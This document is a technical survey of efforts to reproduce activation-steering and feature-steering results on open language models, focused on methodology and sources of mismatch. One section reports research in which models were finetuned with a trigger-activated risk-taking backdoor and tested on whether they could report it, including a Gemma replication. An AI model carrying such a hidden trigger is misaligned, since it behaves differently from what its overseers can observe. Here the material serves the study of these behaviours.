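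The steering had a strong but brief effect. With the first Gemma transcoder, the injected word opened 703 of 720 lines, compared with none of 720 without steering. One typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out," starts with the injected word but still ends on the original rhyme.

By Jacopin's preregistered measure, 38 of the 720 steered Gemma lines ended in the new rhyme group, compared with 21 of the 720 unsteered lines. But this measure includes lines that merely repeat the injected word, "around", at the end. Without those lines, the counts are 23 and 17, a difference that chance could easily produce.

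Stricter counts, which exclude every line containing the injected word, rule out a large increase in lines ending in the new rhyme group but don't demonstrate a decrease. In these counts, 17 unsteered lines end in the new rhyme group and no steered line does. Jacopin concludes that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced on its own, but the numbers don't support that very well. The exclusion removes 703 steered lines and leaves only 17, and at the unsteered rate fewer than one of those would end in the new rhyme.

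All of these tests used features from the transcoder, so a failure could mean that the search had found the wrong features. Activation patching needs no feature, transcoder or steering strength, because it copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. At every layer, the program replaced the activation at the newline in one poem with the activation from the other, and the model then wrote the fourth line.

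Patching the newline had no clear effect on the rhyme. Of 1,260 patched lines, 11 (0.9%) ended in the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 (0.3%) without patching, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The newline did carry some information about the preceding word, since 33 patched lines opened with the other poem's word, compared with 4 at baseline.

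Jacopin calculates that the experiment could have detected a redirect rate of 1.4%. That limit applies to these poems, and because the 1,260 lines come from only seven poem pairings, they are weaker evidence about poetry in general than 1,260 separate poems would be. The experiment used only Gemma because Llama rhymed too rarely on this kind of prompt. The original third line remained in the text, so its last word was still available to the model. Patching tests whether the newline determines the rhyme, and it could leave a plan stored elsewhere intact.

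### "Not recovered" and "refuted"

Jacopin concludes that the effective newline and the plan on it were "not recovered", and says the paper refutes nothing. An earlier version presented improvisation as a finding. Reviewers objected that the evidence didn't support this, and Jacopin agreed.

The model's size is one reason for the caution. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger than the models in the study, and notes that Hanna and Ameisen reported that rhyme planning in Qwen3 models became stronger with size. A model with 2.6 billion parameters might be too small to plan. The study's own size comparison doesn't resolve this, because although Qwen3-0.6B showed larger effects than Qwen3-1.7B for both rhymes, all four were too small to change the text.

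Besides steering, Jacopin checked every feature active at the newlines for a connection to the upcoming rhyme, and found no more connected features there than in the middle of a line. The check looked for decoder vectors that pointed to rhyming words, so it could have missed a more abstract plan. Even Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of their poems. Patching results make a hidden plan at the newline less likely for Gemma, but not for the other models.

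The failures on small models, with features from a different search, therefore mostly limit where the original claim applies. However, the study shows that an open-model experiment can produce a similar curve, with one sharp peak, for a different reason, so anyone comparing only the shapes of the curves would have concluded that the replication succeeded.

### Errors that gave no warning

Jacopin also describes mistakes in the code that did not stop the program or produce obviously wrong output.

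An earlier analysis found rhyme features active at the last token, with activations of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. It used the residual stream after the MLP, but the transcoder was trained on the activation before the MLP. At the correct hook point (the place in the model where the program reads or changes activations), all three values were exactly zero, so the published interpretation relied on inactive features.

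The steering experiments did not reveal this error because they used only the decoder vectors, which were correct. A reconstruction test exposed it. Given the right input, a transcoder should predict the MLP's output. At layer 25, predictions made from the correct hook point had a cosine similarity of 0.945 with the real output, where 1 means the same direction. Predictions made from the wrong hook point were worse than predicting zero everywhere.

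Another error came from an assumption about the marker that some tokenizers place at the start of a text. On Qwen3, the program measured the probability of "self" instead of " myself", with a leading space, but still returned a plausible number. Printing the token that the program looks up would catch this.

Changes to the inference software moved a headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687, even though the model weights were identical. The main conclusion still holds, because the unsteered probability in the Llama experiment is about one in a million. But a shift of 0.09 would be serious for smaller effects. It is larger than the change in sycophancy that Panickssery and colleagues reported for the 13B model in either direction. A reimplementer whose result is off by that much may still have implemented the method correctly.

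Jacopin compared the cross-layer transcoder with another type on Llama. In the first attempt, the cross-layer version changed the probability by only about 0.0000006, which is at the level of noise. The program had ranked features by their effect within their own layer, although they also write to later layers. After the ranking was corrected, the change was between 0.87 and 0.92. A researcher who stopped at the first result could have published a false negative about the whole method.

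### Anthropic's feature steering with open autoencoders

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find and steer features in Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is like a transcoder, but it reconstructs an activation instead of an MLP's output. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried to reproduce the basic findings without access to Claude or its autoencoders.

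Ronge and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of autoencoders called Llama Scope, with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Anthropic's largest autoencoder had about 34 million features for a single layer. Ronge and colleagues justify substituting Llama for Claude by assuming that different models develop similar features. If that assumption fails, we can learn little about Claude from their results on Llama.

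Ronge and colleagues did reproduce the basic effect. One feature at layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese text. Steering it with a coefficient of 2 changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. With a coefficient of −2, a sentence about an ingredient of a Swedish breakfast no longer ended in Arabica coffee. They also found steering most useful in the middle layers. Steering early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering late layers had little influence.

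Other features behaved less predictably:

- A tennis feature with a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. At 2, the answer was tennis.
- A feature for coffee and health made coffee the favourite drink at 5. At 6 and 8, the model first named tea, and at 8 its grammar began to break down.
- A feature with a label about pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird, at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10.

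Ronge and colleagues call this fragility. Their examples show that small changes in the coefficient can be followed by quite different answers, but not how often this happens. They chose the examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative test. They also sampled the text at a temperature of 0.5 with one fixed seed, so the change from coffee to tea between coefficients 5 and 6 could be partly due to chance. Twenty samples at each coefficient would have shown whether the probability of coffee fell.

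The meaning of the coefficient is also unclear. According to Ronge and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues set a feature to a multiple of its maximum activation, such as five times the maximum. In the replication's main text, the new activation is the current activation plus the coefficient times the current activation. In its appendix, the coefficient multiplies the feature's vector, which suggests ordinary addition.

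These rules can give very different results. Suppose a feature has a maximum activation of 10 and the coefficient is 2:

| Rule | New activation if the feature is inactive | New activation if it is at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the maximum | 20 | 20 |
| Current value plus a multiple of itself | 0 | 9 |
| Addition of the coefficient | 2 | 5 |

Under the rule in the main text, steering can't activate a feature that is currently off, which would make it difficult to introduce coffee into a sentence where the coffee feature wasn't already active. The rule in the appendix can also activate features that are off. A reader who wants to repeat the experiment at a coefficient of 2 would have to check the software to see which rule it uses, and someone who applied Anthropic's range of coefficients to the experiment could be using a different scale.

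Researchers choose features by their labels, which can be wrong. Ronge and colleagues found a feature at layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" that responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". Two other features, at layers 6 and 19, had the same label but different effects. Another team therefore can't identify the feature from a report that only calls it "the coffee feature". They need its layer and feature number, and the same autoencoder.

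Later evidence suggests that some of the disappointing results with autoencoders come from how their features were labelled. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replaced the labelling method of Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features. With the new labels, autoencoder steering performed about as well as LoRA, a way of finetuning a model with a small number of additional weights, whereas the earlier benchmark by Wu and colleagues had put autoencoders far behind. If a replication picks features by their Neuronpedia labels and steering fails, the vectors may still be usable.

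### Golden Gate Claude and the Eiffel Tower

Anthropic demonstrated feature steering to the public in May 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. It was online for about a day. Anthropic said the feature came from a middle layer but did not say which one. Outsiders had no access to the model or the autoencoder.

A later attempt to recreate the demonstration used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Eiffel Tower. The substitute feature came from layer 15 of 32, and its highest recorded activation was 4.77. Anthropic had described strengths of five to ten times a feature's maximum, or roughly 25 to 50 for this feature, but values above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The best strength was about twice the maximum, or roughly half the norm of a typical activation at that layer.

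Raj's measure of relative steering strength offers a possible explanation. At layer 15 of the Llama model, activations have a norm of roughly 15, so adding a vector of length 24, about five times the maximum, would give a relative strength of 1.6. In a model with much larger activations, the same multiple could be mild. Without Claude's activation norms, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether this explains the difference.

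The best setting also depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, but steering had no obvious effect on its response to a request for business ideas. At 11, the business ideas mentioned the Eiffel Tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive nonsense. A demonstration on one or two prompts can therefore make the method look much better or worse than it is on average.

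A larger test used 400 prompts and a judge model that scored each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria. The steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Each answer's overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Steering did produce mentions of the tower, but its overall score averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model whose system prompt told it to mention the tower.

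The original setup added a fixed amount to the feature's activation. Holding the activation at a fixed value instead, as Anthropic had done, increased mentions of the tower without reducing fluency. A lower temperature and a penalty for repeated words improved fluency. Steering eight features instead of one made little further difference.

Golden Gate Claude may have seemed so fluent because Claude 3 Sonnet tolerates stronger steering, because Anthropic had a better feature, or because people mostly shared the best conversations. The Llama experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it changed the model, the autoencoder, the concept and the decoding settings all at once. Separating them would require at least a second open model tested with the same concept and scoring.

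### Detecting an injected concept

In another Anthropic experiment, researchers added a vector for a concept to Claude's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. In some trials it did. *introspection or confusion* easily reproduces the effect on small open-weight models, but attributes it to noise from the steering rather than genuine introspection.

The alternative explanation is that a large disturbance makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether something has changed. A useful control is to inject the same vector and ask an unrelated question whose correct answer is "no". If "yes" becomes more common there too, the original answer is poor evidence that the model detected the vector.

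Even a clear result on small models would not settle what happened in Claude. Anthropic found the strongest signs of introspection in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models it tested, so confusion might explain a small model's answer but not the same answer from a larger model. Testing this requires asking Claude the control question with the vector added, which only Anthropic can do.

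## Attempts to reproduce steering results on open models

A team trying to reproduce results on a public model can run the same weights as the original researchers, and often the same code, yet may still not get the published numbers. In one case, the original team released its code and promised scripts that would reproduce the key results with one command, but another researcher's steered model scored at least 21 percentage points below the published accuracy.

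### Steering a base model to reason

Thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, usually do better at mathematics than the base models they come from. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue that base models already have most of the necessary skills but don't use them at the right times. To test this, they built a hybrid in which a base model writes the answer and a thinking model controls the steering.

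The steering vectors were trained instead of computed by averaging activation differences. First, a sparse autoencoder sorted sentences from thinking models' reasoning into categories, such as doing arithmetic or restating the problem. For each category, a vector was then trained to make the base model more likely to write the thinking model's sentences. Another vector, called a "bias" vector, was trained for the thinking model's general style.

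The hybrid writes each token in three steps:

1. The thinking model reads the text so far, and the autoencoder identifies the most active category.
2. The program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, trying several coefficients and several windows (the number of preceding tokens it steers).
3. It keeps the candidate token that the thinking model finds most probable.

This method has no single coefficient to report. A reimplementer needs the whole list of coefficients and windows that the program tries.

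The main result is the share of the gap between the two models that steering closes:

gap recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

The best case used Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and QwQ-32B as the thinking model. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 63.4% and the thinking model 86.4%. The hybrid scored 84.4%, which closed 91% of the gap between them.

In the student report *Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason’*, Nasvytis (2025) tried to reproduce the result for the smallest pair, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, because he lacked the computing power for larger pairs. Nasvytis took the reasoning categories from the original study, trained 15 category vectors and the bias vector, and tested the hybrid on 500 grade-school word problems from GSM8K.

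This pair is a poor test of the method. In the original GSM8K results, its thinking model scored 3 points below its base model, so there was no improvement to recover. The formula would give −3.0 / −3.0, or 100%, but Venhoff and colleagues list the recovery as 0.0%. A successful reproduction would show that steering slightly lowers accuracy, but many faulty implementations would lower it too. MATH500 would have been more informative, because steering raised the same base model's accuracy from 66.2% to 68.4%, and the thinking model reached 78.6%.

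### How the answers were scored

Nasvytis reports that the paper does not specify how to decide whether an answer is correct. By default, the released code has GPT-4.1 judge the full answer against the reference solution, but it also includes a parser that extracts the final number. Nasvytis used the parser because thousands of calls to GPT-4.1 would have cost too much.

A pilot on ten problems revealed a weakness in the parser. It gave the hybrid a surprisingly low score, but when Nasvytis read the answers, six of the ten were correct, as many as for the base model. Some put the number in a LaTeX box and continued the sentence after it, which the parser did not recognise. (The pilot's table lists the low score, 20%, under the thinking model, so two of its columns are probably swapped.) Nasvytis then wrote an extended parser that accepts more formats, and reported both sets of results:

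| Model | Original paper | Original parser | Extended parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 83.8% | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| Hybrid | 80.8% | 51.8% | 59.4% |
| Thinking | 80.8% | 63.4% | 70.2% |
| Hybrid minus base | −3.0 points | −14.6 points | −19.0 points |

The base model beats the hybrid in all three columns, so that part of the ordering was reproduced. Nasvytis says the full ordering was reproduced, with the thinking model second, but the thinking model and the hybrid tie in the original.

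Even the agreement on base and hybrid is weak evidence. With 500 problems, the standard error of the difference between two independent accuracies near 80% is about 2.5 points, so the original 3-point difference could easily be chance. Venhoff and colleagues also report a larger, unexplained difference of 4 points between two unsteered accuracies for the same model. They list Qwen2.5-32B twice on MATH500, once for each thinking model they paired it with, at 59.4% and 63.4%.

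The size of the gap did not replicate. A difference of 14.6 or 19.0 points is much larger than the original 3 and far too large to be chance.

Nasvytis thinks the scoring method is probably a primary cause. It may well explain some of the shortfall, but results from the extended parser are evidence against it being the main reason for the larger gap. That parser added 12.0 points for the base model, 7.6 for the hybrid and 6.8 for the thinking model, so the gap between base and hybrid grew. If the original parser had mostly been missing correct hybrid answers, the hybrid should have gained the most.

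We can also work out how many correct answers the extended parser would have to be missing. Assuming that the answers it accepted are right, matching the published scores would require:

| Model | Answers rejected | Rejected answers that would have to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 108 | 27 (25%) |
| Thinking | 149 | 53 (36%) |
| Hybrid | 203 | 107 (53%) |

More than half of the rejected hybrid answers may have been correct, but that would be surprising because the parser was written with the hybrid's formats in mind. Sending only these 460 answers to the judge would settle the question with far less grading than a full evaluation.

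### Causes that remain confounded

With the extended parser, the base and thinking models scored 5.4 and 10.6 points below the paper's reported scores. Both ran without steering, so the gaps must come from something other than the steering vectors and coefficients, such as the scoring, the prompt, the decoding settings or the software. The hybrid's 21.4-point shortfall probably has some of the same causes, plus any problem with the steering itself.

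Nasvytis mentions several other possible causes: different hardware, a narrower search over coefficients and windows, small implementation differences and an undetected bug. The experiment can't separate them because it didn't vary them one at a time.

Vector training is another possible cause. In a revised version of their paper, Venhoff and colleagues report that training results vary noticeably from run to run, so they train three sets of vectors with different random seeds and keep the set that does best on held-out questions. The revised version uses a different training method, so the variation may have been smaller with the one Nasvytis followed. But Nasvytis trained only one set, and it could have been an unlucky one.

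None of this is much evidence for or against the 91% recovery in the larger pair. Anyone who tries to reproduce that result should also run the bias vector without the category vectors. In the original, this raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, closing 58% of the gap, so a reimplementation with useless category vectors could still look like a partial success.

### Steering methods on 36 models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, ran a much larger generalisation test. They tried three methods on up to 36 open models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had each covered only a few models. None of the three methods is CAA:

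- Function vectors sum the average outputs of selected attention heads, recorded on prompts that contain examples of a task. The program adds the sum to the residual stream at one layer.
- Task vectors also come from prompts with examples, but they replace the activation at one layer instead of being added to it.
- DoLa compares the predictions of the last layer with those of an earlier one and favours tokens whose probability has risen. It changes the output probabilities rather than the activations.

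Function and task vectors are supposed to make a model perform a task without seeing examples. Da Silva and colleagues used 11 word-pair tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, naming a country's capital or translating a word into French. They compared each model's accuracy with the vector and no examples to its accuracy with five examples and no vector. This table gives the percentage of model-task combinations that reached each level:

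| Method | At least half of five-example accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default settings used a strength of 1 and a small number of attention heads, but tried every layer. The full search also tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 64 and eight numbers of heads from 2 to 1,024, which raised the share of combinations that reached the 90% level from 20% to 52%. For almost a third of combinations, someone who used the defaults on a new model would therefore have missed that level because of the settings.

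Even after the search, 24% of combinations stayed below half of the five-example accuracy. These figures are optimistic because, for a 32-layer model, the search picks the best of up to 2,048 settings using only 50 word pairs.

Defaults such as the number of heads don't carry over from one model to another. The original study worked extensively with GPT-J, where about ten heads were enough. On the capitals task, GPT-J almost reaches its best accuracy with 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral 7B v0.3 shows no benefit until the vector includes 128 heads, and it keeps improving up to 512.

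Da Silva and colleagues looked for properties that would predict which models respond to steering, including the number of layers, the type of attention and the stage of pretraining. They found no clear pattern, but they lacked the resources to run controlled experiments.

### An error in the original scoring

Da Silva and colleagues found a mistake in the original evaluation of DoLa. Chuang and colleagues, who introduced the method, had tested it on TruthfulQA by adding up a score for each token of an answer. They treated these scores as log-probabilities but had left out the softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities.

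Unlike log-probabilities, which are never positive, the raw DoLa scores were all positive, so each extra token raised an answer's total. If every token scores 2, a three-token answer gets 6 and a six-token answer gets 12, regardless of content. This favoured long answers, and in many TruthfulQA questions the longest answer is correct.

One of the test's measures is the share of the total score that goes to true answers. For Llama 7B, the results were:

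| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No DoLa | 0.41 |
| DoLa, as originally reported | 0.64 |
| DoLa, with the softmax | 0.52 |
| No DoLa, with a deliberate bias towards long answers | 0.62 |

DoLa still helped Llama 7B after the correction, but about half of the reported gain disappeared. The deliberate bias produced nearly all of the original gain without DoLa. Of the nine other models, only Pythia 6.9B improved substantially, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

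A team that wrote its own evaluation correctly would have got 0.52 instead of 0.64 and might have spent weeks looking for a bug in its own code.

Da Silva and colleagues could not repeat some parts of the earlier studies, even with open-weight models. They skipped the version of TruthfulQA in which models write their own answers, because it needs a GPT-3-based evaluator that OpenAI no longer offers. They also left Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of the task-vector experiments because of changes to caching and tokenization between versions of Hugging Face's software.

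### Risk-taking in Gemma 3

Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o to choose either risky or safe options in multiple-choice questions. The model then described its own attitude to risk accordingly, although the training data contained no such descriptions. GPT-4o is closed, but other researchers repeated the experiment on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, whose activations they could examine.

The main result reproduced in Gemma, whose answers about itself matched its new behaviour after training on the same kind of data (288 questions). Finetuning a single layer with LoRA was enough, and the change amounted to adding almost the same vector at every token. A steering vector trained directly at layer 22 predicted the trained choices on held-out questions even better than LoRA at that layer.

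The two vectors produced similar behaviour, although their cosine similarity was only about 0.5. A reimplemented vector may therefore work even if it differs from the original, so a reimplementer has to compare the behaviour as well as the vectors.

The second result did not reproduce. Betley and colleagues had also trained models with a backdoor that made them take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that these models could to some extent report having a backdoor. In Gemma, the backdoor worked, but the models that had it were less likely to report a backdoor than either the untrained model or a control model whose training had not linked the trigger to risk.

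The first attempt differed from the original only in training the model to play safe, rather than behave normally, when the trigger was absent. With the original design, the control model reported a backdoor less often, but the untrained model still reported one as often as the backdoored models did.

The researchers had considered three explanations: chance, the smaller model and a reversed sign in their code. They concluded that the second attempt ruled out a bug. It makes a simple sign error unlikely, but other bugs remain possible. The backdoor was also much less effective in the second attempt, so there may have been little for Gemma to report. There were only ten questions about backdoors, so the wording of a few could also have affected the result.

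### Steering along a curve

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.2 1B represents a simple statistical belief. They gave the model a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. The researchers then tried to change the predicted mean without changing the spread.

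Their simplest method resembles CAA. It takes the average activation for lists with a mean of 700, subtracts the average for a mean of 300, and adds half of the difference:

x′ = x + 0.5 × (x̄₇₀₀ − x̄₃₀₀)

Steering along a straight path moves the predicted mean to about 500 but makes the spread too large. The average activations for means between 300 and 700 lie on a curve, and the straight path leaves that curve. Steering along the curve keeps the spread close to its original value.

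A reproduction from May 2026 confirmed both findings. The reproduction's author had to guess at parts of a second method, which trains probes (linear classifiers) to recognise each mean and steers along a smooth path between their directions. The author could not tell from the paper how the original team had constructed that path, so chose one of the interpolation schemes in its appendix. The steering strength was also unclear, since a probe's direction doesn't determine how far to move, so the author matched the total movement to that of the first method. With these choices, the predicted mean moved and the spread stayed fairly steady over part of the range, as in the original.

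The interpolation results themselves did not reproduce. Sarfati and colleagues estimated the probe for a mean such as 350 from the trained probes around it, then measured the estimate's similarity to the actual trained probe. The reproduction got much lower similarities. Its author tried two kinds of probe, raw and centred weights, probes with and without a bias term, two layers, one seed or an average of five, and four kinds of interpolation. These options alone give 128 versions, and none of those the author tested reached the published values.

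The published formula may be incomplete. The appendix defines "kernel interpolation" as a weighted sum of the trained probes, with weights

a = G⁻¹k

where G is the matrix of similarities between the probes and k is the average of its rows for 300 and 400. Multiplying that average by the inverse of G gives a weight of one half to each of those two probes and zero to the rest. This is ordinary linear interpolation, which the appendix lists as a separate method. The original calculation probably included another step, such as regularisation, or the formula contains a mistake.

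The author then ran the original team's released code and got the same low similarities. The probes matched the paper's in accuracy and overall structure, so the discrepancy probably arises in a later step. The author suspects that part of the code is missing from the release.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

These cases suggest several checks, each of which narrows down the possible causes:

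| Observation | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Unsteered scores differ from the published ones | Scoring, prompt, decoding settings or software |
| The original code gives the published result, but the new code does not | A coding error or a missing detail |
| The original code does not give the published result | An incomplete release, a changed environment or an error in the paper |
| The new code works on the original model but not on another | A difference between the models, or settings that need retuning |
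| The result changes with a setting that should not matter | A fragile original result |

The unsteered comparison should come first because it takes little compute and needs no steering vector. If the unsteered scores are wrong, tuning the coefficient could hide the problem by introducing a second error that offsets the first.

A team can tell a coding error from a missing detail by replacing parts of its program with the corresponding parts of the original code until the results agree, then checking the part that made the difference against the paper. If the team's version of that part contradicts the paper's description, the team made a coding error, but if both versions fit the description, the paper left out a detail. When the original code isn't available, trying a range of values for the settings the paper doesn't specify can help, but the team should confirm the best setting on new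 data.

Testing a method on the original model first makes a failure on other models easier to interpret. Da Silva and colleagues found an improvement from DoLa on Llama 7B, so a broken implementation probably does not explain why they found none on most other models. The Gemma researchers could not run this check for backdoors, so it is hard to tell whether a difference between the models or a mistake explains their result.

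A result can pass all the other checks and still be fragile. In the belief study, Sarfati and colleagues found that the probes' directions spread over more dimensions from layer to layer, then over fewer at the last layer. The reproduction found the same drop using AdamW, the optimiser used in the original study. With L-BFGS, another standard optimiser, the drop disappeared, and the number of dimensions was low at every layer. Rescaling the activations before training restored part of the drop. The published pattern therefore depends at least partly on how the researchers trained the probes, and may be little evidence about the model itself.

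## Experiments that vary the layer and the steering coefficient

If a paper leaves out the layer or the coefficient, a reimplementer can often find a working value with a sweep. The sweep has to cover both settings together, because a coefficient that works at one layer may be far too weak or too strong at another.

### Why the two settings interact

Raj's relative strength compares the norm of the added steering vector with the norm of the activation. Because activation norms grow with depth and differ between models, the same added vector can be strong at one layer and weak at another.

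Suppose activations have a typical norm of 20 at layer 8 and 100 at layer 24, and the raw CAA vectors at those layers have norms of 4 and 20. With c = 1, the relative strength is 0.2 at both layers, because the vector grows along with the activations. If a team instead scales every vector to length one and uses c = 4 at both layers, the relative strength is still 0.2 at layer 8 but only 0.04 at layer 24. The team might conclude that steering doesn't work at late layers, even though it tested layer 24 at only a fifth of the relative strength it used at layer 8.

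One average norm per layer is usually enough for this calculation. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured last-token activations for 5,918 question-answer pairs. From the fourth layer onward, the standard deviation of the norms within a layer was at most 8.5% of their mean in the four main models and 14.6% in four others. These figures cover only the last token, and the first token of a prompt can have a much larger norm.

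### One multiplier on three models

Maar and colleagues steered rhyming in 23 models with raw mean-difference vectors. Jacopin's rerun covered three of them, with the same prompts, the same multiplier of 1.5 and the same rule for the layer, which is about 80% of the way through the model. This table shows how far that multiplier pushed each model's activations:

| Model | Norm of the vector | Push at a multiplier of 1.5 | Multiplier for a push of 17 |
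|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.0 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.5 | 17 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 116.1 | 174 | 0.15 |

On Llama 3.2 3B, the rerun reproduced the main effect. Steering cut the rhyme rate from 60% to 30%, and all six lines that changed went from rhyming to not rhyming. If changes in both directions were equally likely, all six would go in the same direction about 3% of the time.

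The same multiplier pushed Gemma's activations 29 times as far as those of the smaller Llama model, so comparing the three models at a multiplier of 1.5 also means comparing three steering strengths. Rescaling the multiplier, as in the last column, removes that difference, but Jacopin found that the effect still went in opposite directions in the two model families when the pushes had the same length. On Gemma, steering made rhymes more common, by 20 percentage points at a multiplier of 1.0.

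That comparison used pushes of the same absolute size in both models. Jacopin doesn't give the activation norms, so the pushes may still have differed in size relative to each model's activations. Even if the relative sizes were equal, the two vectors may not do the same thing, because each comes from its own model's activations.

### The shape of the response curve

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived how the output changes with the coefficient. They used a simplified language model in which every token belongs to exactly one concept and every context contains tokens from only one concept. They also assumed the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly and that steering acts directly on the output scores, with no layers in between.

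The result depends on a number M for each token. It is the average log-probability of the token after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. Their definitions imply that steering with coefficient c changes a token's probability from p₀ to

p(token) = p₀(token) × e^(c × M(token)) / S

where S is the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary. A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the current average. But the average rises with c, because tokens with a high M take up more and more of the probability. Most tokens therefore rise, reach a peak and fall again. Only those with the highest M keep rising.

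Here is an invented example with three tokens, steered towards joy. M is 0 for "the", 2 for "happy" and 4 for "ecstatic".

| c | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.574 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 0.975 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at about c = 1.1. Someone who tracked only that word would find a large increase at c = 1, a small one at c = 2 and a decrease at c = 4. The decrease would look like the effect of a vector with the wrong sign, although the concept's total probability is almost 1 by then. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their model this total always rises with c, along an S-shaped curve.

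They also derive how steering affects cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. When the steering coefficient c is near zero, cross-entropy rises in proportion to c², so doubling a small coefficient roughly quadruples the increase. In a real transformer, the increase eventually levels off because, at very large coefficients, the activation consists almost entirely of the steering vector. The model's normalisation rescales it to a fixed length, and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

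Experiments on eleven language models mostly agreed with the theory. The probabilities of individual tokens peaked as predicted. To measure the concept's presence, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each steering strength and had a judge model label them. Most curves of the concept's presence against strength were S-shaped, but some dipped where punctuation became the most likely next token. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then leveled off at the extremes.

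Jacopin's sweeps of rhyme features produced three shapes: a rise followed by a plateau, a rise followed by a decline, and a steady decline from the lowest strengths. These could all be parts of the same kind of curve, since a peak near the bottom of the tested range would leave only the decline visible. This reading is only plausible, because the theory covers mean-difference vectors and not transcoder features. The same reasoning could explain the opposite effects in the rhyming experiment, since two models that receive equal pushes can be on opposite sides of a peak.

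A reimplementer who tests only one coefficient therefore can't tell whether a weak effect comes from too little steering or too much. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest coefficient at which the output doesn't clearly degenerate, then searching below it for the one that expresses the concept most strongly within a set limit on cross-entropy. The theory also predicts that the peak varies between prompts, which fits the Eiffel Tower experiment.

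### Predicting the layer from the training activations

A full sweep needs a separate steered run for every combination of layer and coefficient. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a score that takes little compute could replace most of these runs. The score, d′, comes from Braun, who used it to predict for which datasets steering would work well.

To compute d′ for a layer, the experimenter draws a line through the average positive activation and the average negative one, and records where each training activation falls along it. If P⁺ and P⁻ are the positions of the positive and negative examples, then

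d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½ × (var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)))

If the two means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4. With a standard deviation of 2, the groups overlap heavily and d′ is 1. Multiplying every activation by ten doesn't change d′, so the experimenter can use it to compare layers whose activation norms differ. Computing it takes no extra runs of the model, because the experimenter has already recorded these activations to build the steering vector.

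Hundia and colleagues used five of the behaviours from the original CAA paper and three models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, in versions trained to follow instructions. The full sweep covered 22 layers and five coefficients from 1 to 10, which makes 110 steered runs per behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs, and trying the three highest took 15. They then calculated how much of the best layer's improvement each shortcut recovered:

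recovery = (selected − unsteered) / (best − unsteered)

They did this for multiple-choice questions and for open-ended answers, where they extracted the vector in three ways.

| Test | Activation used for the vector | Median recovery, top layer | Median recovery, top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended | Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended | Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
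| Open-ended | Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The version that used the last token of the prompt took its contrast from system prompts with instructions to show the behaviour or its opposite.

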